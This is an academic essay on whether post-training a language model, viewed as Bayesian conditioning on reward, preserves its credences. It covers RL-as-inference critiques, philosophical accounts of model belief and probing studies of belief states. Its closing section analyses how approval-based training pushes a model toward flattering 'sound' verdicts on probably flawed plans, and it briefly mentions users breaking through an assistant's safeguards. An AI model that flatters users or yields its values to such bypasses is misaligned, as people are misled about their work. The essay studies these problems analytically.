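The conditioning view grew out of research that treats reinforcement learning in general as probabilistic inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards variety as well as success, is equivalent to exact inference when each action has a fixed result, and to variational inference when chance affects the result. Writing a reply is an example of the first case, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text.

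Such equivalences depend on what counts as optimal. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) defines optimal behaviour as the whole posterior distribution over behaviours instead of its mode, which makes mixing optimal by definition. The proof that mixing loses reward still holds, but expected reward is no longer the only thing the policy should maximise.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) examines whether the resulting "posterior" expresses an agent's uncertainty at all. Its test problem has N actions. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 either always pays 2 or always pays −2, and the agent doesn't know which. All the others pay slightly less than 1, for example 0.999. If the two possibilities are equally likely, actions 1 and 2 each have a 50% chance of being the best action, and the rest have no chance.

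The standard framework weights each action by exp(expected reward/β). The expected reward of action 2 is zero, because its two possible payoffs cancel out. With ten actions and β at 1, the probabilities come out as follows:

| Action | Chance of being best | Standard framework | K-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 50% | 10.7% | 9.6% |
| Action 2 | 50% | 3.9% | 13.3% |
| Each of the other eight | 0% | 10.7% | 9.6% |

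The standard framework gives each action that can't be best more than twice the probability of an action with an even chance of being best. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the share of action 2 to about 1 in 200,000. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the "posterior" generally isn't closely related to the agent's own probability that an action is optimal. They write that the framework can still describe the structure of useful algorithms, but that its probabilities then "play the role of dummy variables".

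The error leads to large losses when the agent can learn from what it does. Trying action 2 once permanently reveals its payoff, so the ideal agent tries it immediately, and either keeps it or loses 3 and returns to action 1. Its expected loss is 1.5 relative to an agent that knew the payoffs. Under the standard framework, the loss grows at least in proportion to the number of actions, because the agent wastes its tries on the other options.

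One fix is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. On the test problem it loses 2 on average. Its output probabilities are credences that each action is the best one. For the coin, Thompson sampling would draw a bias from the posterior and call heads if the bias exceeded one half, which happens 89% of the time. So a single state of belief can give 67% for "the next toss will be heads", 89% for "heads is the better side to bet on", and 100% for the call itself.

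K-learning, the repair that O'Donoghue and colleagues favour, averages exp(reward/β) over the possible rewards instead of averaging the rewards first. This gives more weight to actions with uncertain rewards and makes action 2 the most probable one. They prove a limit on how far the K-learning policy can diverge from each action's true chance of being best. But the limit is loose when β is small. At β = 0.1, K-learning gives action 2 a probability of 99.9%, though its chance of being best is still 50%.

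This critique concerns agents that explore an unknown environment, and a deployed chat model doesn't usually update its weights after each reply. The critique also doesn't address the prior. In the test problem every action starts with equal weight, whereas the reference model's probabilities may already contain a good forecast. The warning that probabilities built from exp(reward/β) need not be credences still applies to chat models.

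### How much of the forecast remains

Defenders of the conditioning view can reply that the KL penalty, which anchors the model to its base model, preserves part of the base model's forecast. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a post from the company Conjecture, argues that this penalty keeps the entropy (the spread) of a model's outputs near the base model's, but concedes that the mathematical bound may be too loose to matter. In a comment, gwern objected that token-level entropy can miss the collapse, because a model may vary its wording and still reach the same outcome every time.

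For a single uncertain answer, the anchor is weak. Once β is below about 0.27, calling heads every time scores higher than the original 67% mixture, even after the penalty. The optimum still gives both answers some probability. If the reference model's output matches its credence and only correct calls earn reward, then at β = 0.2 credences of 55%, 67% and 90% become output probabilities of 67%, 91% and 99.8%. The outputs keep the order of the credences, and someone could work back to the credences if they knew β, the exact reward and every other feature it favours, and knew that training had reached the optimum. The reply does not apply to training recipes that drop the penalty.

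A further reply is that some outputs report the model's credence. Suppose a model must write a percentage p for a claim, and receives a reward of 1 − (1 − p)² if the claim is true and 1 − p² if it is false. With a credence of 80%, writing "80%" has an expected reward of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for "100%" and 0.75 for "50%". This reward is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected reward is highest when the written number matches the credence. The best policy therefore writes "80%" with probability 1, and that number is still an honest report of its credence. Ordinary ratings of replies don't guarantee that an honest number gets the highest expected reward.

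The reply that concedes the most to the choice view is that a model still needs probabilities somewhere to choose well. Suppose a model is told in the prompt that correctly calling heads pays 1 and correctly calling tails pays 3. Calling heads is then better only if the probability of heads exceeds 75%, so a model with a credence of 67% in heads should call tails. To choose well whatever the payoffs, the model needs to represent the 67%, or something from which it can compute it. If the payoffs were equal on every prompt, it would only need to register whether heads had outnumbered tails. How much information about the probability a model needs to keep therefore depends on how varied the decisions in its training were.

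## The view that beliefs remain behind the choices

On a third view, a chat model can have beliefs that its output probabilities don't measure, just as a caller who says "heads" every time may still know that the coin lands heads 67% of the time. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that carries information about the world and guides action. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour. A chat model could meet one of these criteria but not the other, so the two camps can disagree about whether post-training has destroyed a belief.

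### Beliefs as internal states

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) first ask whether language models represent the world. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. The researchers fitted probes, simple functions that estimate a quantity from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). The probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

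A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the board state, because the activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe could have learned the rules of Othello in training and computed the board from those moves. Researchers therefore also edit the activations, for instance to change a square from black to white, and check whether the model's next move changes accordingly. If it does, the model uses the state that the probe found.

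*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for counting a model's representation as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know. Coherence requires it to treat a claim, its negation and its paraphrases consistently. Uniformity requires the same method of reading it to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to draw on it when producing output.

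Accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found a representation of truth. On settled questions, true statements are also widely believed and easy to check online, so the probe may have found one of these properties instead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested a published probe that had scored over 80% on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

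These criteria apply to the internal state, so a model can meet them even if its outputs are incoherent. A model that has learned to say "yes" for reward may affirm both a claim and its opposite most of the time. But the network might still contain a state that assigns a probability of 70% to the claim and 30% to its opposite. If that state influenced the replies, it would be a good candidate for a belief.

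Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human credences don't work on it. An experimenter can offer a person a dollar if one claim is true or a dollar if another is, and see which bet the person takes. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can read and alter every activation in the model, and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

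### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists don't require any particular internal state for belief. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of situations and are easy to derive. The idea that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to apply but predicts almost nothing else about the apple.

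Attributing beliefs to a language model makes its replies easier to predict. If a user writes that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, a model may reply that Lu reads French and holds office hours. A full account of the weights and training data would also explain this reply, but nobody could easily use it to predict the next one. The hypothesis that the model believes Lu is a French history professor predicts both. Attributing beliefs can help even when the model makes things up. A model that says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard will probably also place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if the model contradicted itself on every question, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

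On this view, beliefs and desires have to be attributed together. A model that always calls heads on a coin toss might think heads is likelier and want to be right, or think tails is likelier and want to be wrong. Varying the payoffs can narrow this down. If heads pays 1, a model that wants the payoff and has a credence of two thirds in heads will switch to tails once tails pays more than 2. The switching point reveals the credence, even though the model always answers heads below it and always answers tails above it.

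The main difficulty for this view is that small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One of their replies is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the changing answers, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The second reply fits a model trained on human approval, but the more insincerity an interpreter allows for, the less any single answer can be evidence against the belief they attribute to the model.

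The 2026 version of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper adds evidence from agents that write software. These agents break a goal into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Millière's opposing argument that current alignment training creates only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, and they leave the question open.

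### What would count as losing a belief

The two accounts give different verdicts on several things that post-training might do:

| Effect of post-training | Representationalist | Interpretationist |
|---|---|---|
| An answer's share rises from 70% to 99%, while an internal state still encodes 70% and guides replies | Credence kept | Kept if behaviour in varied situations still fits 70% |
| The internal state remains but no longer affects replies | Lost | Depends on the replies alone |
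| Different machinery produces equally consistent replies | Lost, unless the new machinery contains a state with the same role | Kept |
| The internal state remains, but replies contradict each other from prompt to prompt | In doubt | Lost if the contradictions are widespread |

For an interpretationist, post-training can also create beliefs. A base model may name one capital of Australia when continuing a careless forum post and another when continuing an encyclopedia. If the chat model says "Canberra" everywhere, the belief that Canberra is the capital explains its behaviour better than it explained the base model's. But a 99% probability for that answer still wouldn't show how confident the model is.

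A representationalist can also find that a network has lost only part of what it believed. For example, a network trained only on equal payoffs might lose its credence of 67% but keep the cruder belief that heads is the better bet.

### Whether findings about internals need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that a state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief. They suggest it could instead be an acceptance, a notion they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People accept a claim when they treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. A lawyer can argue on the assumption that a client is innocent while privately doubting it. Acceptances also influence what people say, have to fit together to some degree, and can occur in many subject areas.

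The difference between belief and acceptance matters for chat models because post-training rewards replies that treat certain claims as settled. A probe might therefore find what the model accepts for the purposes of its job rather than what it believes. Friedman and Duede point out that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances change with the practical stakes. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model responds. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make such a fine distinction.

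They support the general point with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. Experiments with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed.

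Representationalists can reply that behaviour is the weaker source of evidence about language models. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that we have much less behavioural evidence about these models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to them. Their account also includes behaviour, since a state that never affects the output fails the test of use. This answers the charge that representationalists ignore behaviour, but it doesn't rule out acceptance, because an accepted claim affects the output too. A better test would combine the methods by raising the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, and checking whether the internal state changes. Friedman and Duede don't reject work on internals, and this experiment would give both sides something they ask for.

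### Who or what would hold the belief

Even if a chat model's replies express beliefs, it isn't obvious whose they are. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-belief" for what a system has when people can interpret its behaviour as showing a belief, and leaves open whether it is a real one. He rejects the most obvious holder, the trained network. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise the reasons: a model is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. They report that Goldstein and Lederman (2025), who approach the question as interpretationists, also think that no attribution of beliefs and desires adequately predicts a model's behaviour as a whole.

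The hardware is not a better candidate. Successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers instead chooses the thread, a conversation that continues even if the machines or the model behind it change. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports his comparison of the thread to an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and which customers can use even though it runs on many computers.

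Birch (2025) objects that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is not enough for a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the network also stores information about each token and uses it at later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction that follows 100 tokens can draw on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens. Some of the links carry plans. For example, when Claude had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the next line.

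Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour one model's processing of one conversation, a narrower candidate than the thread. If a different model took over halfway through the rhyme, it would receive the words so far but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". The same model on another machine would rebuild almost exactly the same internal states from the transcript.

On this account, each conversation with the chat model is a new holder of beliefs, so no holder exists both before and after post-training. The question becomes whether these conversations form the same beliefs that conversations with the base model would have formed. Someone who treats the network as the holder instead can use Goldstein and Levinstein's distinction between representations stored in the weights, which persist between conversations, and those in the activations, which arise in response to a prompt. Post-training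 could then preserve or erase a stored belief, in the ordinary sense of those words.

The last candidate is the character the model plays. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously both a character within one conversation and a character that recurs across all of a model's conversations. When a user breaks through an assistant's safeguards, the assistant's apparent beliefs and values may all change at once, which looks more like a switch to a different character than one character changing its mind. Beckmann and Butlin also cite work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026), in which the internal direction that separates true claims from false ones depended on the character the model was playing. If this holds generally, a probe detects what the character takes to be true, and the network may have no separate beliefs of its own.

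Birch regards the characters as projections by the user. Keeling and Street (2026) dispute this in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. If characters do have beliefs, the Assistant may have acquired most of its own in post-training. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training selects the Assistant from the many characters that a base model can play and refines it.

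A base model raises the same question before any post-training. It can continue an astronomy textbook or a flat-earth pamphlet, and will assert things in one that it denies in the other. The base model that couldn't tell an expert from a careless writer gave the right answer 54% of the time, but neither writer has a credence of 54%. The figure includes uncertainty about who is writing, so it can only belong to the network or to its processing of that text. Anyone who reads a base model's probabilities as beliefs is already attributing them to something other than the writers the model can imitate.

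### Doubts about all such beliefs

Some researchers deny that either kind of model has beliefs, which would mean that post-training has none to destroy. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into a view on which a model's text gets its meaning from human authors, so the model needs no beliefs of its own. But they also find that this view has trouble explaining new names. A model asked to invent a name for a historical figure can call Robespierre "Marion Starlight", a name no earlier author has used for him. On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone. Lederman and Mahowald treat such cases as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, but they grant that a defender of the library view could deny that the new name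 refers to anyone.

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, base their scepticism on how models learn. They argue that pretraining and fine-tuning both teach a model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has are about statistical relations between tokens. In their example, a person asked for directions to New York University remembers facts about trains, whereas a model has only information about which tokens tend to occur together. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment.

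Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a training objective doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but they came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model may predict a physics textbook better if it represents some physics. The point about "bat" holds only for the network's first step, because later layers revise each token's vector in light of the words before it. The description of fine-tuning fits SFT but not RLVR, which rewards a mathematical answer for being correct, however likely it was as text.

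Hattangadi and Schoubye also stress how little a model's processing resembles a person's. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) criticises several arguments of this kind and notes that people can attribute mental states to animals without assuming those states work exactly as they do in humans.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its holder can revise it in response to strong counterevidence. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so this condition seems to rule out belief. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models learn from the prompt. A model that reads that a coin landed heads in 7 of 10 tosses can revise its forecast for the eleventh, even though it will start the next conversation without that evidence. Helton's condition may therefore allow beliefs in the activations but not in the weights, where representations can guide what the model says but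 users cannot change them.

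## Whether base models had a posterior predictive to begin with

Post-training can destroy a posterior predictive only if the base model had one. Training with log loss guarantees one only under ideal conditions, which large language models may not meet, so researchers have tested the models directly. Some check whether a model's forecasts obey rules that a Bayesian's forecasts must obey, and others look for the posterior inside the network.

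### The martingale property

Take again the coin that landed heads in 7 of 10 tosses, for which an observer with a flat prior gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 2/3. If the eleventh toss is heads, the observer's forecast for the twelfth rises to 9/13. If it is tails, the forecast falls to 8/13. The observer expects heads with probability 2/3, so the average of the two possible forecasts is

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 2/3

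Every Bayesian who thinks that the order of the data doesn't matter (statisticians call such data exchangeable) has forecasts with the martingale property, which means that the expected next forecast equals the present one. Given the first ten tosses of a coin, for example, such an observer must assign the same probability of heads to the eleventh and twelfth tosses. Suppose instead that an observer gives heads a probability of two-thirds on the next toss, and would move to 75% after heads and to 60% after tails. This observer lacks the property, because their expected forecast after the next toss is 70%, which is higher than their present one.

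A forecaster can satisfy the martingale property, meaning that its expected next forecast equals its current one, without being Bayesian about a coin's bias. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 2/3 and moves a tenth of the way towards each result. Its forecast becomes 70% after heads or 60% after tails, which average to 2/3 when weighted by its current forecast. But it ends at 63% after heads then tails and at 64% after tails then heads, whereas a Bayesian estimating a fixed bias would give the same forecast for both orders. Violating the property is therefore stronger evidence against the Bayesian description than satisfying it is evidence for it.

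Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned the property into a test that doesn't require knowing the right forecast. They put some data in a prompt, let the model continue the series with its own samples, and repeated this up to 200 times. If the data are coin tosses, heads should be as common in the second half of a Bayesian's continuations as in the first, apart from sampling noise. They also checked whether each toss was as strongly correlated with the next toss as with later ones, as it should be for a Bayesian. To estimate how much noise to allow for, they ran the same procedure on an actual Bayesian model.

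The tests covered Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3 in two sizes (2.7 and 170 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through instruction tuning, a form of post-training, so the other four can serve as the baseline.

### Coins, bell curves and patients

In the first experiment, the prompt described independent tosses of one coin of unknown bias, then listed 20, 50 or 100 of them. When the continuation was half as long as the data, most models stayed within the range of the Bayesian reference. The main exceptions were GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3. Models left that range more often when the continuation was twice as long as the data. When Llama-2 and Mistral continued a series of 100 tosses for another 1,000, the drift was worse, and one of the two outcomes became steadily more common.

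The second experiment used draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. After 100 draws around a true mean of −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property within 50 further draws. When the true mean was 0, the models often satisfied it. GPT-3.5's samples varied too little, with a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the draws have a variance of 1 must forecast with a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the variance of the draws. This task is harder than the coin task partly because a number such as −1.3 takes several tokens to write.

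For the third experiment, Falck and colleagues wrote patient records for an invented disease, which 70% of patients with a fever had, compared with 30% of patients without one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the Bayesian reference. Both models are post-trained, however, so we can infer little about base models from their results.

Falck and colleagues also measured how uncertain each model was about the coin's bias by estimating the bias from each continuation and calculating the spread of the estimates. For a Bayesian, this spread roughly halves when the data quadruple. It shrank at close to this rate for the larger GPT-3 and Mistral, but too slowly for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5.

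They conclude that the experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They also suggest that instruction tuning may have worsened the results, because GPT-3.5 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on the coin checks and the two models are otherwise similar. But this compares only one pair of models, and GPT-3.5 was the only model to pass the bell-curve check. Additional training with log loss helped, as theory predicts. After fine-tuning on 10,000 series from coins of random bias, the smaller GPT-3 passed more of the coin checks, though it still failed some.

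### What the drift rules out

Falck and colleagues overstate the failure when they write that a model which violates the property does not follow "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". A language model's token probabilities always define one joint distribution over whole texts, so its forecast for the twelfth toss is always the probability-weighted average of its forecasts after each possible eleventh toss. The drifting models fail a narrower requirement, that the eleventh and twelfth tosses get the same forecast. They do not treat the series as exchangeable, even though the prompt describes it that way.

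Even a good Bayesian reasoner might not treat text as exchangeable, because people who type "random" digits fall into patterns, lists end, and documents change subject. Falck and colleagues allow for something similar by supposing that a model has a small chance, at every step, of no longer treating the text as a series of tosses. If that chance is 1%, the model will stray within 25 steps in 22% of continuations, and within 100 steps in 63%. They kept most continuations short for this reason. Straying is a weaker explanation for the failures on the bell curve, because those occurred within 50 draws.

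Any set of forecasts is Bayesian if the hypotheses are unrestricted, since each possible text can be its own hypothesis. Calling a model Bayesian is therefore informative only if the hypotheses are specified in advance. The simplest candidate, a single coin of unknown bias, fits the larger GPT-3 and Mistral fairly well over short stretches, but it doesn't reliably fit any model over long ones.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

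Coin tosses are an unusual task for a language model. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions instead. They told the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same common-sense question over and over, one letter per line, and read each option's probability from the token probabilities. Averaged over many runs, these probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Most of the drift disappeared if the prompt already contained five answers the model had given separately to the same question. Fine-tuning with a penalty on drift also reduced it, without lowering accuracy.

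Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property requires the average to stay level, but a level average doesn't establish the property. It is also unclear whether the model settles on a belief about the question. The letters it gave earlier are no evidence about which option is right, so a Bayesian forecasting the right answer would ignore them from the start. Kim and colleagues suggest that the list of earlier answers summarizes for the model how varied its answers are. But a model that just copied the proportions in the list would also produce a level average. The experiment used a post-trained model, so it can't show how a base model would have behaved.

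### Belief states in small transformers

Besides testing whether a model's forecasts are Bayesian, researchers can test whether its internals compute the posterior that a Bayesian would need. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) gives an example simple enough to work out by hand. A source writes 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the text begins gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3.

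Suppose the first token is 1. The step that always emits 1 is twice as likely to have produced it as the random step, which emits 1 only half the time. The observer therefore assigns probability 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the cycle starting again with 0. If the next token is also 1, it must be the random bit, and from then on the observer knows the position exactly. The observer's probabilities over the hidden steps are its belief state.

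A belief state can contain more than a forecast of the next token. Before seeing any token, the observer gives 1 a probability of 50%. An observer who knows that the random bit comes next gives 1 the same probability, but also knows that the token after the random bit will be 0.

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it to predict sequences from Mess3, a process with three hidden states. A belief state here is a set of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, given the sequence so far. Because the probabilities add up to 1, each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers recorded the residual stream, the running set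 of activations that each layer reads and adds to, and fitted a linear probe that estimated each probability as a weighted sum of those activations. The estimates reproduced the fractal closely, and the match improved as the network's prediction loss fell. They also found that the inferred belief states carried information about the entire future of the sequence, although the training had scored only the next token.

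Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from two versions of Mess3. Each sequence came entirely from one version, and no single token revealed which, so the network had to infer both the source and the source's hidden state. On new sequences, a linear probe accounted for about 98.5% of the variation in the correct belief states. A linear probe can find some structure in almost any network, but for an untrained network the figure was only about 45%. The belief states varied in five dimensions and the next-token forecasts in only two, so the probe can't have been reading the forecast alone.

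These networks still don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures* (Piotrowski et al., 2025) derives the update that circuits in transformers trained on Mess3 carry out. This update deviates from ideal Bayesian updating in predictable ways, because the architecture limits what the circuits can compute.

### The same structure in language models

A network trained on nothing but Mess3 has every reason to learn Mess3. A language model would have to work out such a process from the prompt. According to Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Balcells and colleagues (2026) found that open language models do this. As they read a sequence from a hidden process, the models rebuild the geometry of its belief states. They also use it causally, so that changing the state changes the output, and they keep components of it that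 make no difference to the next token. This result is the closest counterpart in language models to the small-network experiments, and the components that the next token doesn't need are its most telling part, since a model could do without them if it computed only its next forecast. (How later training affects these states is a separate question.)

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the small open model Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's forecast closely matched the curve. When the researchers varied the curve's mean from 300 to 700, the model's activations lay along a smooth, bent path. Varying the spread produced another such path. Probes could identify the mean at every layer, with 87% accuracy at the first and 99% at the last, but a probe fitted to one stretch of the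 path worked only on neighbouring stretches.

The bend matters when researchers try to change what the model has inferred. To move the forecast's mean from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues first moved the activations halfway along a straight line towards those for 700, which made the forecast far too wide. Moving them along the bent path kept the width much closer to the original. This shows that the activations control the forecast. But they intervened in the last layer, whose activations the model converts almost directly into token probabilities, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether an earlier inference exists separately from the forecast. The probes also recover only the model's inferred mean, not its uncertainty about that mean, and the posterior consists of both.

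A more informative result came when the list switched, after 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, to numbers with a mean of 700. The model's forecast moved quickly to the new mean, while its spread widened and then took about 300 tokens to recover. A Bayesian who was certain that all the numbers came from one fixed distribution would have reached a mean of only about 392 after 300 of the new numbers. The model behaved as if the source could change. A forecaster that expects such changes doesn't treat its data as exchangeable, which may partly explain why language models fail the martingale test on long series.

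None of these experiments used ordinary prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that a transformer that tracks belief states in an artificial language may not do so in a natural one. This is hard to test because nobody can write down the hidden process behind English, or therefore calculate the correct belief state for a probe to match. The paper instead hides a variable with known behaviour in text that otherwise looks natural.

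### Why good forecasts don't reveal the posterior

Even a perfect forecast doesn't identify the posterior that produced it, because different posteriors can give the same forecast. For example, a flat prior over a coin's bias and certainty that the coin is fair both give heads a probability of one half on the first toss. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) shows that the same ambiguity affects earlier studies, which inferred a network's prior by comparing its predictions with those of Bayesian predictors with candidate priors.

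Their alternative is to have the network generate many long continuations of a series of coin flips. The final share of heads in each continuation is one sample from the network's distribution over the coin's bias. This distribution is the prior if the prompt is empty and the posterior if the prompt contains flips. For a small transformer trained on coins of uniformly random bias, both matched the correct curves, including the posterior after 5 heads and 27 tails.

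Other networks learned a prior that their training data didn't require. In one task, each series consisted of draws from an urn of coloured balls, and all the urns in training came from a fixed set. The best possible prior contains only the urns in that set, and networks trained on 8 urns learned it. As the number of urns grew, the networks moved towards a prior that allowed any mixture of colours, although the narrower one would still have predicted the training data better. A network trained on 32 urns approached the broad prior first and the narrow one later. After prompts of 16 draws, comparing posteriors revealed the shift that came with more urns, but comparing predictions didn't. So neither the training data nor good predictions are enough to tell which posterior a network has.

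Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the method transfers to language models. It requires continuations that eventually become exchangeable, and Falck and colleagues found the most drift in long continuations. Even in a small network trained on linear regression, the method gave posteriors for unfamiliar prompts that matched neither candidate. Aswadi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network was following neither candidate or the method had failed.

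### Forecasts of text and beliefs about the world

Even if a base model passed all of these tests on ordinary English, its posterior would still be about the process that produces the text. Ray and colleagues describe pretraining data as a mixture of sources, so the opening "Do not make" might come from a Reddit user or an instruction manual. A predictor has to infer, among other things, which source the text comes from, and some sources are right more often than others.

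Suppose that 60% of forum posts that name Australia's capital say Sydney, compared with 2% of reference works. If the context makes a forum 90% likely and a reference work 10% likely, the correct forecast for "Sydney" is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 54%. If those two likelihoods are swapped, it is about 8%. Both forecasts are correct for the text, but neither is a sensible credence that Sydney is the capital, since the capital's location doesn't depend on where people discuss it. A larger model or more training on the same text wouldn't correct the 54%, because log loss is lowest when the model's probability for the error matches how often people make it.

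The network may still represent the fact that Canberra is the capital, which would help it predict embassy addresses, reports from parliament and the replies that correct the forum posts. The output probability would then combine this knowledge with a forecast of other people's mistakes, and a reader couldn't separate the two from the 54% alone. The output is a better guide to the model's beliefs about the world when the likely writers know the answer, or when their errors are no more common than the model's own uncertainty would warrant. Exam-style questions often come close to meeting these conditions, which helps explain how base models can be well calibrated on them.

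The experiments on belief states can't show whether a model separates truth from what people write. In Mess3 the hidden state is whatever produces the tokens, and no token can be false. A test would need cases like Sydney, where the best forecast of the text differs from the facts.

Whether post-training makes a probability worse depends on the baseline. Suppose that it lowers the probability of "Sydney" in the forum context from 54% to 5%. The new number is a much better credence about Australia but a much worse forecast of forum posts, since the average log loss rises from 0.69 to 1.64.

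## Whether conditioning on approval confuses truth with desirability

Post-training can improve a model's credence about Australia's capital if the raters know the capital. But raters often can't check what a reply says. Their approval is then evidence of qualities such as how well the reply reads or how welcome it is, not of its truth.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. A trainer can condition a predictive model on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there. A thief could produce the same view by putting a screen in front of the camera. The model infers what could have produced the view, so it gives some probability to an undisturbed vault and some to a screen. Similarly, conditioning on a reply being approved leaves open whether it was approved because it was true or for some other reason.

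### A plan that is probably flawed

Suppose a user submits a plan for review, and the reference model assigns a 20% probability to the plan being sound. It also assigns a 90% probability to the reviewer being honest and a 10% probability to the reviewer being a flatterer. An honest reviewer writes "sound" for a sound plan and "flawed" for a flawed one, while a flatterer always writes "sound". The reply is therefore "sound" with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1, or 28%.

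Training now gives "sound" a reward of 1 and "flawed" a reward of 0, with β at 0.5. The conditioned distribution multiplies the weight of every case that ends in "sound" by exp(2), about 7.4, and rescales:

| Reviewer | Plan | Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Sound | "Sound" | 18% | 48% |
| Honest | Flawed | "Flawed" | 72% | 26% |
| Flatterer | Sound | "Sound" | 2% | 5% |
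| Flatterer | Flawed | "Sound" | 8% | 21% |

The probability of the reply "sound" rises from 28% to 74%, that of a flatterer from 10% to 26%, and that of the plan being sound from 20% to 53%. But nobody has learned anything about the plan, and twenty of every hundred such plans are still sound after training, as before.

The reweighting in training makes texts with the reply "sound" more common, but within the model's distribution the plan is still sound in 71% of them. So 53% is the correct frequency of sound plans among the selected texts, but it is a bad credence that this user's plan is sound.

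Approval from someone who knows a little about plans would justify a smaller change. If raters approve the verdict "sound" for 90% of sound plans and 60% of flawed ones, an observer who learns of their approval should raise the probability that the plan is sound from 20% to 27%. If they approve it equally often for sound and flawed plans, the observer should stay at 20%. The size of the update in the table instead depends on the reward and β, which the trainer chooses.

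### Wishful inference and flattery

The table combines two effects. In wishful inference, the model raises its probability that the plan is sound because a sound plan would make the approved reply likely. The model also infers that the speaker is more likely to be a flatterer.

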